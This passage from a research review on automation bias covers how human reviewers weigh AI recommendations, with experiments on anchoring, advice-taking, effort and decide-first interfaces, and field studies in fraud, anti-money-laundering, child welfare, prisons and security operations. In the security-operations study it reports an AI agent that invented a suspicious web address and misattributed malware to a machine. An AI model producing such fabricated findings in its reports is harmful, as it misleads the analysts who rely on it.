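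Collins is right that this result doesn't demonstrate anchoring, but it doesn't demonstrate reasonable updating either. To test whether workers update reasonably, researchers would have to give different workers different figures for the AI's accuracy. If workers told that the AI was 60% accurate followed it as closely as workers told 85%, updating could not be the main explanation.

### Why people both discount advice and move towards it

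The classic evidence for anchoring is a 1974 experiment, which Collins describes, in which Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it landed on. They had rigged the wheel to stop at 10 or 65. People who saw 10 estimated 25% on average, and people who saw 65 estimated 45%. If participants took the spin to be random, it gave them no information about the United Nations, so updating on evidence can't explain the gap. Psychologists have since found the same effect in advice-taking experiments, where people moved towards advice even after hearing that it was useless.

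However, studies of advice more often find that people use too little of it. Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, set up the judge-advisor framework and studied judges who received advice before or after forming their own view. Much of the later work gave judges the advice after they had formed a view. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people gave advice less weight than their own opinion, whether the advice was good or poor.

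*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) shows how heavily people can discount advice. In one experiment, 30 students estimated the dates of 15 historical events, then saw another student's estimate for each and answered again, with a small bonus for accurate final answers. The average weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students gave the advice less weight than their own estimate. In a sample question about when the Suez Canal opened, the first answer is 1905 and the advice is 1830. At the average weight, the final answer would be about 1885. The canal opened in 1869, so the advice would have reduced the error from 36 years to 16, but averaging the two dates would have reduced it to less than two.

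A weight of 0.27 is evidence of influence, because it is above zero, and of discounting, because the adviser was another student and probably knew about as much. So the two findings don't conflict. They compare the same behaviour with different standards. If both people's errors are independent and neither is biased in one direction, the best weight is

weight on advice = (own error)² / [(own error)² + (adviser's error)²],

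where "error" means the typical size (standard deviation) of each person's mistakes. The best weight is 0.5 for an adviser who is as good as the judge, 0.8 for one whose errors are half as large, and 0.1 for one whose errors are three times as large. Someone who gave every adviser a weight of 0.3 would rely too little on the first two and too much on the third. As *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter, points out, even weighting the two estimates equally is a form of discounting when the adviser is an expert.

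Yaniv suggests that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. This account predicts that people who know more about a question will discount advice more, because they have more reasons of their own, and his experiments confirmed this. Treffenstädt (2017) lists two rival explanations in his dissertation, *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*. People may wrongly believe that their own opinions are better, or they may anchor on their first estimate and adjust too little. He finds less support for the anchoring account than for the other two. Discounting may also be a sensible habit, because trusting people too readily outside the laboratory can be harmful, as *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues.

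If people discount advice because they have reasons for their own view, they should behave differently when the advice comes before they have formed a view. Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015) tested this in five studies in *Pushing away from representative advice*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes two of them, in which people guessed a stranger's age from a photograph. In an online survey of 605 people, half received advice before they saw the photograph, and half guessed first and could revise their guess after receiving the advice. The advice was the median guess of a separate group, so it was usually sensible. People who received the advice first had less confidence in it, and fewer of their answers were close to it.

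In a second experiment, with 1,232 people, some of the advice was bad. For example, a participant might read that a 40-year-old man was 20 or 60. People who saw the bad advice first stayed too close to it. They were also less accurate with good advice, because they moved away from it.

Starting at the advice and adjusting from it could explain both why people move away from good advice and why they stay too close to bad advice. If the man is 40 and the advice is 40, any adjustment makes the guess worse. If the advice is 60 and someone adjusts to 52, the guess is still 12 years too high. People who guessed before seeing the advice had their own estimate to start from. They tended to follow advice that was close to their estimate and ignore advice that was far from it, and they were more accurate overall than people who saw the advice first. Both groups did better than people who received no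 advice.

These experiments apply better to risk scores than to recommendations to close or escalate, because a reviewer can't adjust slightly away from "close". Collins notes that with a yes-or-no decision, adjustment is visible only when the reviewer disagrees with the recommendation. A reviewer who started from the recommendation and adjusted too little would look the same as one who defers unless there is a clear reason not to.

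Advice can also affect a reviewer without changing their decision. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022), in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, separate changes in a person's best estimate from changes in how certain they are, and find that advice can make overconfidence worse. An analyst who already meant to close an alert might therefore see a recommendation to close it, feel surer than the evidence warrants and stop looking. This influence would not appear in the record of decisions.

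### The work of disagreeing

The best evidence on effort comes from Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*. They asked 2,784 people in the United States, recruited through the online platform Prolific, to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each person saw ten tables. Each table had a statement above it, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the participant marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and based the errors on mistakes that language models had made on the same kind of table.

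The researchers randomly varied three things. Half the participants had to type in the right value for any figure they marked as incorrect, while the other half only had to mark it. The AI's first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. And half the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus, on top of a £1.95 payment, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The researchers measured performance on the remaining seven tables, where everyone saw the same four wrong figures and three correct ones.

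Having to type the right value made people mark fewer figures as incorrect. They accepted more of the AI's errors, as the effort explanation predicts, but they also rejected fewer of its correct figures. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the extra work (68% compared with 66%, p = 0.028), but did not differ in a regression that controlled for demographics, attitudes and time spent. Beck and colleagues, who published the study in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026, mention the additional accepted errors in their abstract but not the drop in correct figures rejected.

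The extra work seems to have made people demand stronger evidence before they disagreed, without making them worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. This could be more harmful in an alert queue, where disagreeing with a recommendation to close often means writing up a case for Tier 2, while agreeing may take one click. Since nearly all recommendations to close are right, a reviewer who disagreed less often would probably be more accurate overall but miss more real cases. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people judge the AI's output and another make the corrections, so that disagreeing creates no extra work for the person disagreeing.

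The bonus had no meaningful effect on accuracy or on how often people corrected the AI. The experiment could detect a two-point difference in accuracy, so it would probably have detected a large benefit. But the bonus averaged only 7.5 pence per participant offered it, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of larger incentives. The task may also have been too hard for extra motivation to help. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. People who can't judge a figure may reasonably accept the AI's answer, and a larger bonus wouldn't give them the knowledge they lack.

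The quality of the first three figures made no meaningful difference either. This is surprising, because Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly and that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may have arrived with firm beliefs about AI, or may have judged each table afresh. Many may also not have realised how good or bad the first three figures were, since the paper describes no feedback after each answer. Alert reviewers are in a similar position when they wrongly close an alert and never hear about it.

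Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics did. The researchers had measured these attitudes a week earlier in 1,230 of the participants, using a six-question scale. Participants with more negative views caught more of the AI's errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more of its correct figures. The researchers didn't assign these attitudes, so other differences between people might explain the result. Suspicion also helped in this task because four of the seven figures were wrong. Rejecting every figure would have scored 57%, compared with 43% for accepting them all. In a queue where 99.5% of "close" recommendations are right, sceptical reviewers would catch more real cases but might spend far more time on false alarms.

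Because every participant saw the AI's figures, *Bias in the Loop* measures overreliance and underreliance but not conformity. Its random assignment does show that the effort of disagreeing affects how often people disagree, which must be true if the effort explanation is right. The experiment doesn't show that people stopped examining the evidence. Rader and colleagues even found that participants who received advice first were more likely to look for additional information than those who had already made a guess.

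### A reviewer who demands more evidence

The pattern that Beck and colleagues found, with fewer justified and fewer unjustified objections, is what signal detection theory calls a higher criterion. Reversing the formulas for d' and c gives the rates for any reviewer:

hit rate = Φ(d'/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d'/2 − c),

where Φ is the inverse of z. Take a reviewer with a d' of 2 whose criterion rises from 0 to 0.5. In the queue with 20 real cases and 980 false alarms, the results are:

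| | c = 0 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real cases escalated | 84% | 69% |
| Share of false alarms escalated | 16% | 7% |
| Real cases missed | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| False alarms escalated | 155 | 65 |
| Decisions that are correct | 84% | 93% |

The reviewer distinguishes real cases from false alarms as well as before and is right more often, but misses nearly twice as many real cases. The higher criterion avoids 90 wasted escalations but adds three misses, so it is an improvement if a missed case is less than 30 times as bad as a wasted escalation. In the Bayesian example, a missed case is 19 times as bad, so the change is worthwhile. If a missed case were 100 times as bad, the change would do serious harm, but a manager who tracked only accuracy would think the reviewer had improved.

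Seeing hundreds of "close" recommendations a day could raise reviewers' criterion by leading them to expect that almost no alerts are real. They might also assume that the system would have caught anything serious. The criterion can also fall, as it did for Benk and Miller's participants.

A reviewer who updates reasonably also needs more evidence to escalate an alert marked "close" and less to escalate one marked "escalate". In the Bayesian example, the reviewer's own estimate must be above 19% in the first case but only above 0.7% in the second. So different criteria for the two groups of alerts don't rule out updating. A better test is to withhold the recommendation on a random share of alerts and compare the reviewers' criterion on these with that of similar reviewers who never see recommendations. Without a recommendation, reviewers have no advice on that alert to update on or anchor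 to, so a difference would point to a general shift in their criterion.

The same analysis can help detect reviewers who have stopped reading the evidence. Their overall d' may look good because it approaches the system's own. But among alerts that carry the same recommendation, they can no longer tell real cases from false alarms, whereas a reviewer who has only changed their criterion still can.

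### Being on record against the system

A reviewer may follow a recommendation without believing it is right. Yaniv cites research in which accountants working on complex audits sought advice partly to make their decisions easier to justify, and he notes that seeking advice also means sharing responsibility for the outcome. If a decision turns out to be wrong, an analyst who followed the system can point to its recommendation, while one who overrode it has to defend the decision alone. At least one formal model of decisions made with advice includes a penalty for departing from the advice.

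Treffenstädt collects some reasons why people rarely ignore human advisers altogether. An adviser whose advice goes unused may stop offering it, and there may be a social norm that advice from a respected expert deserves some weight even when it is poor. Overriding a software system cannot offend the system, but it might offend the manager who bought it or reads its override log. It is unclear how much of this social pressure remains when the adviser is a machine, because the experiments Treffenstädt discusses concern advice between people.

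The most direct test would be to ask reviewers for a private judgement of the same alerts, with a guarantee that nobody will use it to assess them. If an analyst privately rates an alert as probably real but officially closes it as recommended, the recommendation has changed the analyst's decision but not their belief.

Ordinary records can also help distinguish saving effort from fear of blame, because the two motives should lead to different behaviour on alerts marked "escalate". Where closing an alert is quick and escalating it takes work, a reviewer who wants to save effort will close many of these alerts despite the advice. A reviewer who fears blame will escalate nearly all of them, because closing one that turns out to be an attack would be the hardest mistake to defend. For alerts marked "close", both motives usually favour following the recommendation.

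## Do professionals working through real alerts show the same effect?

Unlike most experimental participants, people who review alerts for a living have seen thousands of similar cases, answer for their mistakes, and use the same system for months. Researchers have studied such reviewers in payment fraud, money laundering, child welfare, prisons and network security, but only the payment fraud studies are experiments. The others rely on interviews or records of what staff did, which can show that reviewers noticed the advice or matched it, but not what they would have decided without it.

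### Payment fraud: two experiments with the same analysts

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) and *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) report experiments with the same three professional fraud analysts. Both studies used past payments to the same large online retailer, whose model gives each payment a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The system approves payments below 500 and rejects those above 617. Most payments that reach an analyst fall between these limits. The analyst sees the addresses, the items, details of the buyer's device and the card's history.

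Each experiment had three stages. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data and the score, and finally the data, the score and an explanation listing the six details that most affected the score. Three standard methods (LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter) produced the explanations. The researchers assigned payments to the stages at random.

Jesus and colleagues made half the payments fraudulent and measured accuracy:

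| Shown to analysts (2021) | Payments | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Honest payments declined | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| With SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

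With the score, the analysts were 25% faster, but their accuracy was little better than chance. The p-value for the drop in accuracy was 0.08, which Jesus and colleagues count as significant but many researchers would not. The rates in the table imply that d' fell from 0.64 to 0.18, so the analysts became worse at telling fraud from honest payments, not just more reluctant to decline them.

On the payments that all three analysts reviewed, pairs of analysts agreed 77% of the time without the score and 63% with it. If all three had moved towards the same score, they should have agreed more often when they saw it. The drop is only weak evidence against conformity, because the analysts shared only about 25 payments at each stage.

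Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the actual fraud rate of 15%, used 500 payments per stage, and let analysts escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work. They measured money lost instead of accuracy, because approving a fraudulent payment costs the retailer more than declining an honest one of the same size.

In this measure, an honest sale is worth four times its price: the price itself plus three times as much in expected future purchases. Approving a fraud costs three times the price, which covers the lost goods, card-processing charges and the risk of attracting more fraud. Declining an honest payment costs 0.8 times the price, because there is a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the future purchases (0.5 + 0.1 × 3). So

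money lost = (3 × fraud approved + 0.8 × honest payments declined) / (4 × all honest payments),

where each term is the total value of those payments. Suppose an analyst reviews nine honest payments and one fraud, each for $100. The honest payments are worth $3,600 in total. Approving the fraud would lose $300, or 8.3%, and declining one honest payment would lose $80, or 2.2%.

The results were:

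| Shown to analysts (2022) | Money lost | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Honest payments declined | Escalated | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51.3 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 57.7 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 65.6 |
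| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67.3 |
| With random details | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant details | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62.2 |

This time the score improved accuracy (p = 0.03), because the analysts declined fewer legitimate payments. They caught about the same share of the fraud, and missing fraud costs more than declining a legitimate payment, so the money lost hardly changed. Amarasinghe and colleagues tried other plausible weights in the formula and found no significant difference in money lost between any of the stages.

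Real explanations slowed the analysts down and did not significantly affect their errors. The analysts did no better with them than with fake explanations made of random details or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in a timestamp. Yet they felt sure of 36% of their decisions when they saw explanations from LIME, compared with 24% when they saw only the score.

The researchers added ten minutes for every escalated payment to represent the senior analyst's work. This adds about 35 seconds to the average decision at an escalation rate of 5.9%, and about 13 seconds at 2.2%. If the published times include this penalty, as the method implies, fewer escalations account for about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved, and the analysts' own work became only about six seconds shorter.

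The drop in escalations may be the most relevant result for alert review. With the score, analysts felt sure of 24% of their decisions, up from 12%, and escalated less than half as many cases for a second look, but they did not catch noticeably more fraud. The money measure is calculated as if senior analysts were always right, so it can't show whether the drop in escalations lost the retailer anything beyond the errors it counts.

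### Why the two experiments disagree

Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the different conclusions to the changes in design, especially the fraud rate and the measure of success. The fraud rate probably mattered. When they had only the data, the analysts declined 25% of payments in the first experiment and 22% in the second, although fraud was more than three times as common in the first. They seem to have relied on the rate they knew from their jobs, and so missed most of the fraud in the first experiment's artificial sample, which had a high fraud rate.

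But this doesn't explain why the score had opposite effects. If we apply the error rates from the first experiment to a queue with 15% fraud, accuracy still falls from 77% without the score to 72% with it. In the second experiment, accuracy rose from 77% to 82%. The score coincided with more declined honest payments in the first experiment and fewer in the second, and this difference remains whichever measure we use.

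Chance is a plausible explanation, because each of the first two stages in 2021 had only about 100 frauds and the drop in fraud caught amounts to about 11 payments. Practice or fatigue may also have contributed, since the stages always ran in the same order. With only three analysts, one person's habits can shift the average. The second experiment deserves more weight because it is larger and closer to the real job, but it doesn't show that scores are harmless to analysts in general.

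Neither experiment separates payments where the score was misleading from those where it was helpful, so neither measures overreliance. The score was also weak advice, since nearly every payment in the sample had a middling one. A score of 560 out of 1,000 indicates uncertainty and gives an analyst much less guidance than a recommendation to approve.

*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations with Simulated User* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a later analysis of the 2022 data, shows that the analysts were not simply copying the score. It calculates how often a random payment that the analysts treated as fraud had a higher score than a random one that they did not. This was the case 70% to 73% of the time in the stages with real explanations. The figure would be 100% if the analysts had declined everything above a fixed score, and 50% if their decisions were unrelated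 to the score. Some of the association would exist even if the analysts had never seen the score, because they and the model look at the same data. The paper gives no figure for the data-only stage, which would have shown how much.

Martin and colleagues also compared the analysts with the model working alone. On payments where the analysts saw the score without an explanation, they lost 9.2% of the possible revenue, while the model would have lost 13.3%. The margins of error overlap, so it is unclear whether the analysts did better.

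### Money laundering: investigators describe the influence

The evidence from banking consists of interviews. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (Gerlings and Constantiou, 2022) reports on 23 interviews at a European bank with investigators, developers, managers, model validators, and the planners who distribute alerts. At this bank, 70 to 100 fixed rules generate alerts about possible money laundering. Across the industry, more than 90% of such alerts are false. The bank was testing a model that scored some alerts from 1 to 100.

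It tried two ways of using the score. In the first, the system closed the lowest-scoring alerts without showing them to investigators, which reduced the investigators' workload by about 20%. A dedicated team checked the closures. In the second, people made every decision, and investigators could see whether the model rated an alert as low, medium or high risk.

One investigator had never looked closely at the numbers but said the rating "influences me quite a bit" and that a high one was a reason to take an alert seriously. Another investigator thought a low score might help some colleagues decide but might also create a "mental bias". A planner did not know what the scores meant. To update reasonably, a reviewer has to work out how much weight the rating deserves, and investigators could hardly have done that if they were as unsure as the planner.

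Gerlings and Constantiou conclude that investigators put little effort into alerts with low scores and more into those with high ones. The interviews make this plausible, but the researchers did not measure how long investigators spent on each alert or how many records they opened. Investigators' own accounts may also be wrong, because people can follow a score without noticing or overestimate its effect on them. If a low score does reduce effort, it could do more harm than a direct push towards closing the alert, because an investigator who opens fewer records is less likely to find one that contradicts the score.

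The researchers suggest hiding the score from investigators or replacing it with an explanation they can use. One planner objected strongly to removing the score, because planners use it to send out the most suspicious alerts first. The bank could show the score only to planners. But investigators who know that the riskiest alerts come first could still guess an alert's score from its place in the list, so the bank might also have to shuffle the alerts within each batch.

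### Child welfare: wrong scores that staff could check

The most encouraging field evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline, where call workers decide which reports of neglect or abuse need an investigation. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied how these workers used a risk score (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020). The tool miscalculated some inputs about families' past contact with child-welfare services, so some of the scores it showed workers were wrong.

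The workers took the scores into account but did not always follow them. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, they sent some low-scoring cases for investigation based on their own experience and information from outside the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that the workers' freedom to override the scores reduced the harm from the errors.

The workers could also look up the family's correct history in the data system when the tool had it wrong, an advantage many alert reviewers lack. A fraud analyst who relies on the same incomplete record as the fraud model has nothing to check the score against. The hotline result therefore applies best to errors that reviewers can check against correct information.

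It is also compatible with a good deal of conformity to the scores. Workers who override some wrong scores may still accept others that they would have rejected unaided, and workers who never saw a score might have done better or worse. But, as De-Arteaga and colleagues fairly point out in favour of field data, people may treat a hypothetical call in a laboratory differently from a real allegation of child abuse.

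### Prisons: 96.8% agreement

Agudo's experiments imitated RisCanvi, a Catalan risk-rating system. Agudo and colleagues cite a report by Saura and Aragó that officials disagreed with its ratings only 3.2% of the time. They also cite an evaluation in which only 18% of the inmates RisCanvi classified as high risk went on to reoffend. Together, the two figures give the impression that officials approve almost anything a poor system proposes.

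The agreement rate does not show this, because nobody knows how often the officials would have reached the same rating alone. The formula from the model of judges and algorithms, agreement = *q* + (1 − *q*)*J*, shows how much depends on that unknown:

| Would have matched anyway (*q*) | Chance of switching otherwise (*J*) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 92% |
| 80% | 84% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 96.8% | 0% |

All four rows produce an agreement rate of 96.8%. If most inmates are obviously low risk, *q* could be high, and the officials might be using a fair amount of independent judgement on the rest. If the ratings are often debatable, the officials must be deferring to the automated rating nearly every time.

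A high-risk rating can be useful if the 18% figure is well above the average rate of reoffending. In the invented queue of 1,000 alerts, only 14% of the recommendations to escalate were right, but they covered 80% of the real cases. The 18% figure also doesn't measure how many inmates with low ratings reoffended.

There are still good reasons to suspect conformity. Officials start from the system's rating, and Agudo and colleagues add that the system does not display the 18% figure, so the officials probably don't know it. Researchers could use the existing records to check whether the system turned out to be wrong in most of the 3.2% of cases where officials disagreed with it.

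### Security alerts: analysts overrule alarms but not reassurance

The records from the field study of the Companion, the AI agent in the university SOC, are more detailed than those from the prison system. Banstola and colleagues kept both the Companion's draft and the analyst's final report for each of 108 tickets. Six analysts took part, all with at least six months' experience, and three of them handled 100 of the tickets.

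The analysts tended to either keep a draft nearly word for word or change it substantially. In 59 tickets, the wording of the final report matched at least 95% of the draft, and in 28 it matched less than 75%. Even a report written from scratch matches about half of the draft, because both describe the same machines and addresses. When analysts changed a draft, they most often kept the investigation and deleted the recommended action.

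The analysts removed a recommended action in 34 tickets and never added one. The published counts also imply that they lowered the Companion's verdict on 8 of the 30 alerts it had called malicious but accepted all 38 of its "benign" verdicts, where a mistake could let an attack through. All 38 alerts may well have been harmless, as most alerts are, but nobody investigated them independently, so the study can't show whether the analysts would have caught a wrong "benign" verdict.

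Analysts did catch errors of the opposite kind, in which the Companion added something alarming to its report. In one ticket, the alert mentioned a known malware sample as background information, and the Companion reported it as if it were on the machine under investigation. The analyst closed the alert as benign. In another, the Companion invented a suspicious web address, and the analyst discovered this by asking where it had come from. Banstola and colleagues reasonably read this as a sign of vigilance. However, both errors gave analysts something specific to check, whereas a search that the Companion failed to make would leave nothing odd in the report.

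The analysts were wary at first, using the Companion on only three tickets in the first four weeks. It became popular after the researchers made it attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted, and analysts used it for 48% of all tickets in the last four weeks of the study. A screenshot shows that a lookup happened and what it returned, but not whether the Companion drew the right conclusion. In the malware mix-up, the Companion had looked up the sample on VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, so a genuine screenshot of that page would have supported a false claim.

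One of the heaviest users eventually said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." An analyst who always uses it no longer makes unaided decisions to use as a baseline. The Companion both gathers evidence and gives a verdict, so a useful experiment would keep the evidence on every ticket and withhold the verdict on a random half. That would show how much the verdict influences analysts beyond the evidence.

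Professionals can also use AI without asking it for a verdict. Banstola and colleagues cite a ten-month study of 45 SOC analysts who used language models mainly to interpret technical data and improve their writing, and made the decisions themselves.

None of these studies covers content moderators or the staff at AI companies who examine accounts flagged for misuse. Their work resembles the work studied in some ways, but applying these findings to them is a guess until someone compares their decisions with and without automated recommendations.

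### Does expertise protect reviewers?

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) suggests that professionals may be less prone to automation bias. It compares nine studies that found the bias with four that found little or none. All four in the second group had tested experts on tasks from their own work.

Of the studies that found bias, five used crowd workers who had no stake in the task, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two gave experts a task unlike their normal work, and three gave experts a realistic task and found much weaker evidence of bias. These subgroups add up to ten, not nine. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias in earlier research came from participants who had no incentive to check the advice.

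Professionals doing their own job seem less prone to the bias than crowd workers, and the difference is worth taking seriously, but it has several possible causes. Professionals know more, care more about the result and have a more familiar task. If their knowledge protects them, it should still help at the end of a long shift, but if their motivation does, a tired analyst with 200 alerts left might behave much like a crowd worker. The type of task may also matter, since most of the studies that found bias used prediction tasks, which Ziadeh and Knoche consider harder.

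Experts are hard to recruit, and a study with only a handful of them can easily miss an effect that would be obvious among hundreds of crowd workers. If we count the studies that did and did not find bias, we treat such a miss as evidence that experts resist it. The count can also be unstable. In the fraud experiments, the same three experts, working on the same kind of payments, would count as harmed by the score in 2021 and as helped, or at least unharmed, in 2022.

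A better test compares people with different amounts of experience on the same task. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers in Dratsch's mammography experiment were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still far less often than when the suggestion was correct. Similarly, Yaniv found that people who know more about a question discount advice more heavily. So the survey is probably right that experts show a weaker effect, but the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that they are immune.

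Experts' advantage is less certain in an alert queue. As they work, they also gain experience of the system, and they may stop checking after a long run of correct "close" recommendations. At the retailer, and in the bank's first test, the system had also dealt with many of the clearest cases already, so people were left with a larger share of cases in which even an expert has reason to be unsure. Ziadeh and Knoche note that people rely on AI more when a case is ambiguous than when the answer is obvious from the data.

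## Does it help to make reviewers decide before they see the advice?

In the experiments that varied the order, deciding before seeing the advice changed final decisions by a few points at most. The system can also delay the advice, show it only when the reviewer asks for it, or show it only when the reviewer disagrees with it. These designs change when reviewers see the advice and on which alerts, so each leads to different mistakes.

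### Four ways to hold the advice back

In a decide-first interface for card payment alerts, for example, the first screen shows the payment details and two buttons, "close" and "escalate". After the reviewer presses one, a second screen adds the recommendation and lets them keep or change their decision. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) describes a version for eye doctors, who submit their own assessment before the AI's results appear. A clinician with one year's experience said that seeing the decisions of a supposedly accurate model "might cause me to make premature assumptions".

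With a forced wait, the reviewer sees the payment immediately and the recommendation after a fixed delay, such as 30 seconds. The reviewer doesn't have to record anything during the delay.

With advice on request, a third button reveals the recommendation. The reviewer can close or escalate the alert without ever pressing it.

In the disagreement design, as in decide-first, the reviewer first decides without seeing the system's recommendation. If the decision matches the recommendation, the next alert opens. If it doesn't, the reviewer sees the recommendation and decides again.

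### The experiment that set the agenda

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the first three designs, which they call *cognitive forcing functions*. The term comes from medicine, where it covers checklists, time-outs and other steps that interrupt a quick judgement and make people reason. The researchers suspected that people rarely examine recommendations individually and instead develop a general rule for when to trust the system.

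The 199 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, looked at photographs of meals. For each meal they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then chose a replacement with a similar flavour and fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals.

There were six conditions. One had no AI, and two showed the AI's advice immediately, with an explanation. (One of these two also stated the AI's confidence when it was unsure.) The other three were decide-first, a 30-second wait and advice on request. Each participant worked through two blocks of 12 scored meals, with a different design in each block. The results for picking the ingredient were:

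| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Three forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs cut overreliance by 16 percentage points, but people without AI still did much better on the meals the AI got wrong. For the full decision, including the replacement, overreliance was 30% with immediate advice and 26% with the forcing designs, a difference that could easily be chance.

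Overall accuracy rose by only one point. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so a 19-point improvement on those alone should have raised overall accuracy by almost five points. Participants must therefore have done worse on meals where the AI was right, and the published averages imply that their accuracy there fell from about 72% to 67%. Buçinca and colleagues don't report this drop, and its size is approximate because their averages come from a statistical model.

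The experiment is weaker evidence for having reviewers decide first than its reputation suggests, because the main results pool all three forcing designs and the differences among them were not significant. It supports holding advice back, but it doesn't show whether a team should ask for a first decision, impose a wait or add a button.

Participants rated the forcing designs more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64 for immediate advice. They also trusted the forcing designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, though neither difference was significant. People who liked and trusted their system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A team that chose an interface by surveying its reviewers could therefore pick the one that produces the most overreliance.

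Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by "need for cognition", a measure of how much a person enjoys mental effort. The forcing designs reduced overreliance from 77% to 57% among participants above the median and from 50% to 37% among those below it, though the second drop was not statistically significant. They conclude that the designs mainly help people who already enjoy mental effort, and could widen the gap between them and others.

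That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other doesn't show that the groups differ. When the AI was wrong, the share of correct ingredients rose by nearly the same amount in both groups, 21 points in the first and 17 in the second. The results for the full decision give the claim more support, with gains of nine points in the first group and three in the second.

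Asking reviewers more questions doesn't always reduce overreliance further. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some first answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some about what would happen if a step changed, and some answered both kinds. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most and did not add to mental load. Asking both kinds seemed no better, and possibly worse. Participants still thought the "what if" questions were more helpful.

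### The cost in time

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) compared recommendation-first and decide-first interfaces on logic puzzles about prescribing medicine to aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one the remaining 20%. The second of two experiments had 316 participants, some of whom saw a timer that recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. Overreliance here means choosing the AI's medicine when it was inferior or wrong, and the accuracy score gives half credit for an inferior medicine.

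| | Recommendation-first | Decide-first |
|---|---|---|
| No timer: seconds per puzzle | 76 | 79 |
| No timer: overreliance | 41% | 36% |
| No timer: accuracy | 77% | 79% |
| Timer: seconds per puzzle | 41 | 55 |
| Timer: overreliance | 59% | 44% |
| Timer: accuracy | 74% | 76% |

Without the timer, none of the differences was significant. With the timer, deciding first reduced overreliance by 15 points and added 14 seconds per case, but accuracy did not differ significantly. At these speeds, a reviewer would finish 88 cases an hour when seeing the recommendation first and 65 when deciding first, so a team that switched to deciding first would need about a third more reviewers for the same caseload.

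Alert reviewers usually work under time pressure, so the lower half of the table probably applies to them better. The extra time it takes to decide first may also help some people more than others. In an exploratory analysis of people who saw a mixture of designs under time pressure, those who tended to overrely on recommendations were right on 55% of hard puzzles when they saw the recommendation first and 70% when they decided first. The rest were about as accurate either way, but slower when they decided first.

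Making reviewers wait for the advice also slows them down, unless they answer before it appears. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on time-critical medical decisions, the recommendation appeared after a delay. The recommendation was wrong in 102 instances. In 31 of these, participants answered and moved on before it appeared. In 58 of the other 71, they had already chosen an answer by the time it appeared, and they changed only three of those answers.

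Because of the wait, these participants mostly either decided before seeing the advice or never saw it. This protected them from wrong recommendations, but the same delay can make a correct recommendation arrive too late. With a 30-second wait, the advice would have reached the retailer's fraud analysts partway through a typical decision, but an analyst who closes an obvious false alarm in ten seconds would never see it.

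### Advice on request

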